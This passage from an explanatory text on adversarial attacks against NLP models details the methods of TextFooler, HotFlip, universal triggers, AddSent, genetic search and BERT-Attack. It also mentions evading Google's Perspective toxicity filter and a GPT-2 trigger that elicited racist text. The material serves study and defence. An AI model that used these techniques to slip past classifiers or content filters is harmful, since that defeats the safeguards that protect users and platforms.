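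Roth and colleagues say human judgement is still the best test of meaning, but people's answers depend on how the question is worded. People tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues therefore asked judges whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 to 5, and required an average of at least 4. Ten judges rated each pair, and typically only about five of them chose the most common answer. When asked whether film-review sentences were real or computer-altered, people wrongly called unaltered sentences altered in 186 of 1,000 judgements.

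The human judges cost six cents per answer, or 60 cents for a pair, which is affordable for a few hundred finished examples but not for every candidate in a search. Attackers therefore filter candidates automatically and, at best, ask people to judge a sample of the results. Many published attacks have done badly when people judged them.

### The four parts of an attack

A distance rule is only one part of an attack. In *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library by some of the same researchers, every attack has a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints and a search method. They described 16 published attacks this way. Here is TextFooler applied to the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence:

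| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any label other than "positive" |
| Allowed changes | Replace a word with a neighbour in the corrected embeddings |
| Constraints | Same part of speech, enough word and sentence similarity, no changes to common function words such as "by" and "the" |
| Search method | Rank the words by their influence on the output, then replace them in that order until the label flips |

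The attack found "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labelled negative with 100% confidence. Replacing one part of an attack, such as its goal, gives a different attack. The same swaps and search could, for example, try to change every word of a translation. Separating the parts also helps when comparing attacks, because a higher success rate may come from a better search or from looser constraints.

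### How many versions are there?

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has 10 acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has 11 options, so the sentence has 11²⁰ possible versions. If the attacker may change at most two words, there are 19,201 versions: the original, 20 × 10 = 200 with one change, and 190 × 100 = 19,000 with two, because there are 190 pairs of positions. An attacker who appends 20 tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 has far more sequences to choose from, but only 20 × 99,999 of them differ from any given sequence by exactly one token.

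| Search | Versions | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| At most two word changes | 19,201 | 19 seconds |
| Any number of word changes | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 21 billion years |
| One swap in 20 free tokens | about 2 million | 33 minutes |
| Any 20 free tokens | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁸⁹ years |

Replacing words at random does little to fool a model. On Yelp reviews, Kuleshov and colleagues found that random replacements lowered one network's accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.5%. Replacements chosen to fool the network, which changed about 10% of the words, lowered it to 33.2%.

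Most attacks therefore search locally. A greedy search tests every single change, keeps the best one and repeats from there. For the 20-word sentence, the first round tests 200 versions and the second 190, so two changes take 390 tests instead of 19,201. Using gradients to predict which swaps are worth testing can reduce the number further.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

A greedy search can miss the best combination of changes. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general. They also found conditions under which a greedy search must come reasonably close.

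Let S be the set of positions the attacker may change, and f(S) the highest score for the attacker's target label that changes at those positions can produce. Adding a position never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word alone. The function is submodular if each added position helps less when the set is already larger. For any set Y that contains X, and any position i outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

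Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. To see why, suppose the attacker may change m positions. At any point in the search, adding all m positions of the best solution would close the remaining gap to the largest possible increase. Since gains shrink as the set grows, the separate gains of those positions add up to at least that gap, so one of them closes at least 1/m of it. Greedy search picks a position at least that good, so after m rounds at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap is left. This fraction is a quarter for two changes and never more than 1/e.

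Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two kinds of network. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which applies filters to successive windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and the network must omit softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) and dropout (which randomly switches off units). The proof also covers only substitutes that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries forward only a single number. Its weights on that number must be positive, and its activation function must flatten out as its input grows.

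Practical networks rarely meet these conditions. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units rather than one. In large language models, the effect of one token depends on the others, so two swaps may have almost no effect separately but a large effect together. For example, if each swap raises the score by 0.01 alone but the pair raises it by 0.6, a greedy search will first choose a third swap that raises it by 0.05 and may never find the pair.

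Even the way an attacker measures progress can break submodularity. In the film-review classifier, lowering the score from 0.84 by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.18, and lowering it by another 0.5 raises the loss by 0.24, so the second change helps more. Without submodularity, greedy search loses its guarantee but may still succeed. It works well in this classifier because the score is a sum of word contributions.

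### Adding a sentence instead of editing one

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the distance problem by leaving the original text unchanged. The models they attacked answered questions by selecting a few words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Paraphrasing the paragraph automatically was too unreliable, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they added a sentence to the end that resembled the question but didn't answer it. The correct answer stays the same as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict it, which is easier to check than whether two texts mean the same thing.

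Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it first swaps "domestic" for its antonym, "foreign", and "ABC" for a nearby name in embedding space, "NBC". Neighbours with a different meaning cause problems in synonym attacks, but this step relies on them. Next, it takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park". About 50 rules then combine the pieces into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the answer. The attack tries the remaining versions and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

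A second method, AddAny, appends ten words that need not form a sentence. Even a list of 1,000 common words allows 10³⁰ sequences, so AddAny searches locally. It starts with random words, then goes through the positions one at a time, trying 20 random common words and every word in the question. At each position, it keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected score. Calculating that score requires access to the model's output probabilities.

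The score is F1, which measures how well the words of the model's answer match the correct one. Across sixteen published models, AddSent reduced the average from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang tried more variants on four of the models:

| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| AddSent, worst of up to five sentences | 31.3 |
| One approved sentence chosen at random | 43.4 |
| AddAny | 6.7 |
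| AddAny without words from the question | 46.1 |

The third row shows how much an attacker gains by giving up grammar, and the last shows that much of this gain came from repeating the question's words. The random sentence needed no access to the model. AddSent's sentences also worked well against models they weren't built for, which scored between 32 and 40, while AddAny's word strings mostly lost much of their effect.

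People's scores also fell on AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5. But AddSent keeps the worst of several attempts, so it picks up people's occasional mistakes. With one added sentence chosen at random, they scored 89.2. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent paragraphs that had fooled one model and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer. When the four models failed, 96.6% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

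Training on similar sentences raised one model's F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

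## How can a gradient choose which token to change?

AddAny, Jia and Liang's word-by-word search, had to run the model once for every word it tried. An attacker who has the model's weights can skip most of those runs, because one gradient gives an estimate of how each possible swap would change the loss. The estimate is often wrong because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a swap is a large one. Most methods therefore use it only to shortlist candidates, which they then test on the model.

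### From a direction to a word

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues made an early attempt in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). They attacked a network that reads a film review one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. The state feeds back into the network in a loop, so an attacker can't compute the gradient in the ordinary way. The researchers therefore unrolled the loop into a chain, with one copy of the network for each word.

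The classifier had a dictionary of 10,000 words and an embedding of 128 numbers for each. For every word in a review, the attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each of the 128 numbers would make the current label less likely. A fast-gradient-sign step would almost never produce the embedding of a dictionary word, so the attacker instead picks a word in the review, subtracts its embedding from that of every dictionary word, and substitutes the word whose differences have signs closest to the desired ones. If the label hasn't changed, the attacker repeats this with another word.

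This changed the network's label for all 2,000 training reviews, with an average of 9.18 substitutions in reviews that averaged 71 words. Before the attack, the network classified all of those reviews correctly but only 78% of new ones, so the training reviews are a slightly odd test of how easily it can be fooled.

The altered reviews often read badly. "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", which the network classified as positive. The rule compares only the signs of numbers in embeddings, so it doesn't favor words that fit the sentence. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

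Looking only at signs also ignores size. In the small classifier from the first section, raising the loss on "film was great" means lowering the first number of an embedding and raising the second. Replacing "great" with "film", "was" or "superb" does both, so the rule rates all three equally, although they have different effects on the score.

### A swap as a vector

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to give every swap its own number. Replacing "great" with "superb" changes the one-hot vector from (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The swap itself is therefore the vector (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), with −1 in the place of the old token and 1 in the place of the new one. The gradient of the loss J with respect to the one-hot vector also has one entry per token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results leaves only two terms:

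estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where a is the current token and b is its replacement. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it assumes the loss keeps its present slope all the way from one token to the other.

An embedding is the table row that a one-hot vector picks out, so the same estimate can be written with embeddings:

estimated change in loss = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ.

The dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For "great", the gradient was about (−0.10, 0.02). The step to "superb" is (−3.0, 0.6), which gives an estimate of 0.31. The table compares the estimates for all four possible replacements with the results of running the classifier on the new text.

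| Replacement for "great" | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| superb | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| was | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| film | 0.22 | 0.29 |

All the estimates are too low, but they rank the words correctly, and the attacker needs only the ranking. "Lamp" ranks first, but "film was lamp" is no longer praise, so an attacker who must preserve the meaning has to skip it and use "superb".

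The embedding form is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, choosing token swaps that make a model's output less useful for training a copy of the model.

### What the estimate saves

The attacker can get all of these estimates with one forward pass, which runs the text through the model to find the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and measuring them all exactly would take 13,800 forward passes.

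For several changes in a row, HotFlip replaces greedy search with beam search, which keeps the best b altered texts after each round and extends each one. HotFlip scores a series of changes by adding up their estimates, and it computes a new gradient after each change:

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃.

Here x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after change c₁, and x₂ is the text after c₁ and c₂. With a beam of width b, a gradient-guided search for r changes takes about br forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would take about brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For 20 changes to the 200-character text with a beam of 10, the gradient-guided search takes about 200 passes of each kind, while the exact search would take nearly 2.8 million forward passes.

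HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. An insertion pushes every later character in the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of swaps. It divides the estimate for the series by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, because otherwise a long series could score higher just by having more terms.

### HotFlip against a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a network that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to alter the meaning. In one report, about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with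 95%.

With a beam size of 10, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the reports, even when only wrong answers with at least 0.9 confidence counted. Greedy search succeeded less often, especially at high confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were swaps, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

A typo can do this much damage because the network builds a word's embedding from its characters. After one edit, the embedding may be closest to that of a quite different word. Changing "local" to "loral", for example, made "moral" its nearest neighbour, and changing "lowered" to "owered" made "powered" its nearest neighbour. A model that takes whole words as input would treat both misspellings as the same unknown word.

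The edits had little effect on people's accuracy. In a test with 600 reports, half of them altered, crowdworkers had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

Because HotFlip is fast, the researchers could also use it for adversarial training. They compared it with two other ways of producing altered training examples:

| Training | Error on unaltered reports | Attack success rate |
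|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered texts worked better than training on noisy embeddings, but the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly blame a shortcut in training, where HotFlip computed one gradient and made all its changes at once. The test-time attack used beam search and was stronger than anything the model had trained on.

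Whole words were much harder to swap than characters. On a film-review classifier, the researchers required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. They also ruled out changes to common function words and swaps between forms of the same word. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had got right. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The estimate works just as well for words as for characters, so the number is low mostly because the constraints allowed few swaps.

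### When the estimate misleads

In the film-review example, the estimates put the words in the right order because the loss always rises as the score falls. Most losses are less orderly. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, a and b, and an attacker wants to lower the loss

(a − 1)² + (b − 2)².

The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, −4). The estimated change for a swap to (a, b) is therefore −2a − 4b. Four tokens are available:

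| Token | Estimated change | Actual change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −18 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | −12 | −4 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 | 8 |

The estimate ranks the token at (3, 3) first and predicts that the loss will fall by 18, though it can fall by at most 5. Swapping in that token doesn't reduce the loss, because the step goes past the lowest point and up the other side. An attacker who computes the actual loss for each of the top three tokens will find the one at (1, 2), which brings the loss to zero.

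For this loss, the actual change equals the estimate plus a² + b², the square of the distance moved, so the estimate's error grows quickly with distance. Tokens with faraway embeddings can look much better than they are if those embeddings lie in roughly the right direction.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked search systems by composing passages that the systems would return for many different queries. The swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, but the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time.

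*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the shortlist in an attack on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The attack targeted 30% of the tokens in each text, aiming to raise the model's average loss, which was 3.9 on unaltered text. Trying only the top-ranked candidate at each position raised the loss to 8.91. A shortlist of 100 raised it to 11.65, though the second 50 candidates added little. Random tokens produced a loss of about 8.5, close to the result for the top candidate alone, but this comparison understates the gradient's usefulness a little. The attack keeps the original token whenever no candidate raises the loss, so it makes fewer changes with a shortlist of one. With a shortlist of 50, the attack raised the loss more than random tokens at the same positions did on all six models tested.

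Testing more candidates takes time. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) attacked a classifier of toxic comments and counted the character changes needed to alter its label. Ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed 4.5 changes on average, while random changes needed 56. A version that tested many more candidates needed 3.2 but took almost three times as long per comment.

Testing candidates at many positions also makes a search more likely to include the best one. In the version of HotFlip that Su and colleagues studied, each round picks one position in the passage at random and tests 150 tokens there. When they instead spread the 150 tests across all 30 positions, with five tokens at each, the set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the single position. One reason is that the 150th-ranked token at any position is rarely worth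 testing.

Gil and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the search, using pairs of texts from before and after each HotFlip change. The network learned to predict which character to replace and with what. It needed no gradients from the model under attack, so they could use it on Google's Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity and whose model isn't public. After an average of five changes per comment, Perspective no longer rated 42% of 136 toxic comments as toxic. In a separate test, human judges called 87.6% of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of the originals.

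### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip starts again with every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to search for a universal trigger. With t_adv for the trigger, t for a text and ỹ for the label they wanted, the task is to

minimise, over t_adv, the average of loss(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) over the texts t in a dataset.

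Here f is the model and the semicolon means that the trigger comes directly before the text. For a film-review classifier, the search goes like this:

1. Start with the trigger "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the loss for the label "negative" on each review, and average the gradients for each of the three trigger words.
3. For each position, use the first-order estimate to find the 20 words in the vocabulary that promise the largest fall in the loss.
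4. Working from left to right, test those candidates on the batch and keep the best.
5. Repeat with a new batch until the trigger stops changing.

Estimating the effect of every word in the vocabulary takes less time than one forward pass through the model. The averaging in the second step makes the trigger universal, because a word that helps the attack on one review but hurts it on the next gets a poor estimate.

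Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest embedding of a real token, but that search converged more slowly. Relaxation methods later developed this idea by searching over continuous mixtures of tokens.

Without restrictions, the search would find words like "awful", which really do make a review more negative, so the researchers banned every word in a sentiment dictionary. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

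Neither trigger gives a reader any reason to change their mind about a film, so these are clear adversarial examples.

### What triggers revealed about a dataset

The same search did even more damage to entailment models. In the SNLI dataset, the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the second sentence. To find it, they averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA. They then tested whether the triggers transferred to a model left out of the search, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words.

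| Correct answer | Added word | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy | DA-ELMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Follows | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Follows | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradicts | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradicts | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

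The held-out model was no safer than the other two when the second sentence followed from the first. With "nobody" in front, DA classified 99.43% of those pairs as contradictions.

To find out why, the researchers looked at how often each word appears with each answer in the training data. They used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, answer) = log [p(word, answer) / (p(word) × p(answer))].

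PMI is zero if the word and the answer are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" had the highest PMI with "contradicts", and most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for their target answers. The models had apparently learned to predict the answer from certain words in the second sentence, regardless of the first.

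If that is right, an attacker shouldn't need a gradient. Wallace and colleagues tried words with very high PMI for "contradicts", and DA's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". Contradictions were harder to attack, with accuracy falling by an average of 8 to 19 points. The researchers suspect that models tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit that tendency, because it can't repeat words from a first sentence that changes with every pair.

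But some of these triggers may change the right answer. "Sad" was one of the most effective words, and DA answered "neutral" for 94% of the pairs that contained it. If the first sentence doesn't mention the man's mood, "neutral" is a fair answer to "sad a man is sitting". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking models, found a similar problem. Its most effective triggers made supported claims appear refuted, partly by reversing their meaning. When the search also had to keep the meaning similar, those triggers lost most of their effect. The near-zero accuracies on SNLI are therefore good evidence that models rely on single words, but they probably overstate the number of real errors.

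### Planting an answer in a paragraph

For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues put a trigger in front of a Wikipedia paragraph. Each trigger contained a fixed wrong answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions or "january 2014" for "when" questions, and they used the search to choose the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly that wrong answer.

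They built the triggers for BiDAF, a fairly simple model, and tried them on three others. In each cell of the table, the first success rate is for a trigger built on one copy of BiDAF, and the second for a trigger built on two separately trained copies.

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% / 34.4% | 21.9% / 28.9% | 4.2% / 7.3% | 15.4% / 33.5% |
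| When | 44.0% / 39.4% | 20.8% / 25.1% | 31.4% / 24.8% | 18.0% / 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7% / 42.9% | 9.4% / 14.4% | 5.9% / 30.7% | 9.4% / 8.4% |
| Why | 31.6% / 31.6% | 14.2% / 14.2% | 49.7% / 49.7% | 20.6% / 20.6% |

The search returned the same trigger for "why" questions both times. For the other questions, using two copies made the attack weaker on BiDAF but stronger in seven of the nine tests on other models. A trigger that has to fool two models can rely less on the quirks of either.

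Some of the success on other models comes from the planted wrong answer rather than the words found by the search. When the researchers inserted only the wrong answer, it fooled QANet on 19.2% of "when" questions, compared with 20.8% for the full trigger from one copy of BiDAF. Most of that apparent transfer is QANet picking the inserted date. On BiDAF itself, the surrounding words made much more difference, raising the success rate on "where" questions from 16.9% to 46.7%.

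When the researchers changed the planted answer from "new york" to "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger alone, the success rate on BiDAF rose to 49.2%. When they cut each question down to its first word, the triggers worked every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF seems to pick something of the right type, such as a place or a date, in surroundings that resemble those of an answer. The rest of the question gives it some protection against the trigger, but often not enough.

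Word statistics explain less in question answering than they did for SNLI. The researchers built 20 triggers for each question type from words that often appear near answers, and even the best was only slightly more effective than inserting the answer alone.

Removing any word from a trigger made it weaker on BiDAF, but sometimes stronger on other models. A shortened trigger for "where" questions fooled the ELMo version 51.3% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the full trigger. The full trigger evidently included words that helped only against BiDAF. But the researchers had to query the ELMo version to find out which words to remove, so the higher figure isn't a result of transfer alone.

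### From labels to generated text

A language model has no fixed set of labels to target, so Wallace and colleagues targeted a kind of content instead. They wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2 produce racist text regardless of what a user wrote next, and they searched for six tokens that made a set of thirty racist sentences more probable on average. They couldn't target one particular sentence because GPT-2's output depends on the user's text, which it tends to continue grammatically. Replacing one token can change how the tokenizer divides the text around it, so after every replacement the search turned the trigger back into text and tokenized it again.

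The resulting trigger was a string of fragments with no clear meaning. The researchers generated 100 continuations from the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and judged 63 of them to be explicitly racist. The same trigger also worked on a model with 345 million parameters, where the figure was 58. One word in the trigger named an ethnic group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples, so it can't account for the effect. The researchers labelled the samples themselves and acknowledge that such judgements are highly subjective.

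GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, so the trigger only had to make one kind of continuation more likely than others. GCG, a method from 2023, applies a similar search to models trained to refuse requests.

### Using the search to find out what a model knows

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to study how much BERT and RoBERTa, models trained to fill in missing words, had learned without further training. A hand-written prompt for a film review might be the review followed by "this movie was" and a blank, where "fantastic" counts as positive and "terrible" as negative. AutoPrompt searches for better words to put before the blank. As with universal triggers, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tests them on the model and keeps the best, but it tries to make the correct answer more probable.

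The best prompt for RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the hand-written prompt. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. On a test of general facts, such as where a person was born, BERT's first answer was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. The search couldn't use proper nouns or any answers from the training data, so it couldn't write common answers into the prompt.

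These scores are lower limits on what a model knows, because a better prompt might always exist. Neither the automatic prompts nor the hand-written ones did much better than chance on two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and one test of entailment. AutoPrompt also needs labelled examples, and when most of them have the same label, the prompt it finds often just makes that label more likely.

### Triggers that sound natural

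A person or a simple filter could easily spot "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produces more fluent triggers by using a text generator that turns a list of continuous numbers into a phrase. The attack uses the gradient to adjust those numbers in small steps, as it would adjust pixels, instead of searching the vocabulary directly. The generator's training keeps the phrase reasonably natural.

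Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the word-by-word search and added two filters. The first accepts only common patterns of parts of speech, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun. The second uses GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. The search then maximises

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5.

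The small factor brings perplexity, which can reach 100,000, onto the same scale as the classifier's loss. The 5 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

One trigger, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is more fluent than the earlier ones. Triggers of this kind cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. On negative reviews, "wondrously radiant vitality" and similar phrases cut it from 89% to 12%. But these phrases use the kind of words that Wallace and colleagues had banned. If a review opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film, a reader could reasonably call it mixed, so the classifier's answer may not be an error. It remains to be seen whether a fluent phrase that expresses no opinion would work as well.

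The gradient also matters less when the attack can use sentiment words. When Arockiaraj and colleagues drew the candidates at random but kept the same filters, accuracy on positive reviews still fell to 9%. Words like "worthless" are common enough in a vocabulary built from film reviews that a random sample will often contain one.

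## Can changes that keep the meaning fool a text model?

An attacker who can only send texts to a classifier and read its answers can't compute its gradients. But if the answers include probabilities, the attacker can delete a word, run the classifier again and see from the change in probabilities how much that word mattered. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built several attacks that search by this kind of trial and error and try to use only replacements that keep the meaning.

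### TextFooler, one word at a time

The best known of these attacks is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever plot" a probability of 0.92 for "positive". (All the probabilities and similarity scores in this example are invented.) TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability falls. If F(X) is the probability of the correct label for the text X, and X∖w is the text without the word w, then

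importance(w) = F(X) − F(X∖w).

If a deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability, which moves that word up the ranking.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| clever | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The attack leaves function words such as "a" and "with" alone, because changing them tends to break the grammar. It goes through the other words in order of importance and does the following for each:

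1. Collect up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the corrected embeddings.
2. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech.
3. Discard any that make the sentence too different from the original, according to a sentence encoder.
4. Run the classifier on each version that is left.

If any version changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the probability most and goes on to the next word.

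For "charming", suppose the neighbours are "charm", "seductive", "delightful", "lovely" and "enchanting". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm" and the encoder removes "seductive". The classifier then gives 0.90 with "delightful", 0.86 with "lovely" and 0.64 with "enchanting", so the attack keeps "enchanting". For "clever", three candidates survive the filters. The probability falls to 0.55 with "smart", 0.44 with "ingenious" and 0.31 with "crafty". The last two change the label, and TextFooler picks "ingenious" because that version has a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for "crafty".

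The result is "A enchanting film with a ingenious plot". Both articles are now wrong because the procedure never adjusts the words around a swap. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the replacements.

On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per text. Much of the drop came from how TextFooler ranks words to decide which to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, the classifier still got 68.3% right. An older recurrent network did worse than BERT, falling from 89.8% to 0.3% on long film reviews.

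Jin and colleagues also had people label the original and altered sentences, and the labels agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for entailment. Some failures were obvious, such as changing "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Others were subtler. If the first sentence mentions a kid running, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" in the second makes "neutral" the correct answer.

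### Breeding altered sentences

TextFooler never undoes a swap, so it can miss swaps that work only in combination. A year earlier, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues had used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many partly altered texts as candidates at once (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

Their attack starts with 60 copies of the text and swaps one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours. It then uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and swaps in the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

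The attack then picks pairs of copies, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier. It builds a new text from each pair by taking each word at random from one copy or the other, then makes one more swap. If one copy has "enchanting" and the other has "ingenious", the new text may have both. The attack carries the best copy into the next round unchanged and runs for up to 20 rounds.

The genetic search succeeded 97% of the time against a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and it changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy search using the same kind of swap succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. On entailment, where the sentences averaged only nine words, the genetic search succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23%. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", along with two milder swaps, changed the network's answer from negative to positive. Twenty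 volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

Some attacks need only the model's predicted label, not its probabilities. The one in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) swaps random synonyms into up to 30% of the positions until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and uses a genetic search to improve the result. Because this search starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, it doesn't have to measure progress toward a wrong label, which the label alone wouldn't show.

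### Letting BERT choose the words

A fixed table of neighbours gives the same replacements for a word in every sentence, so it might list "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". Two attacks from 2020 instead generated replacements with BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ran BERT once on the whole text and took its most likely words at each position. They left the original word visible, because if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT has no reason to prefer it to "dog". For sentiment they also removed antonyms with a dictionary. They compared their attack with the two earlier ones on BERT classifiers:

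| Texts | Attack | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Genetic | 90.9% → 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| IMDB film reviews | TextFooler | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB film reviews | BERT-Attack | 90.9% → 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG News reports | Genetic | 94.2% → 51.0% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| AG News reports | TextFooler | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
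| AG News reports | BERT-Attack | 94.2% → 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews, and the three attacks didn't follow the same rules about which swaps were acceptable.

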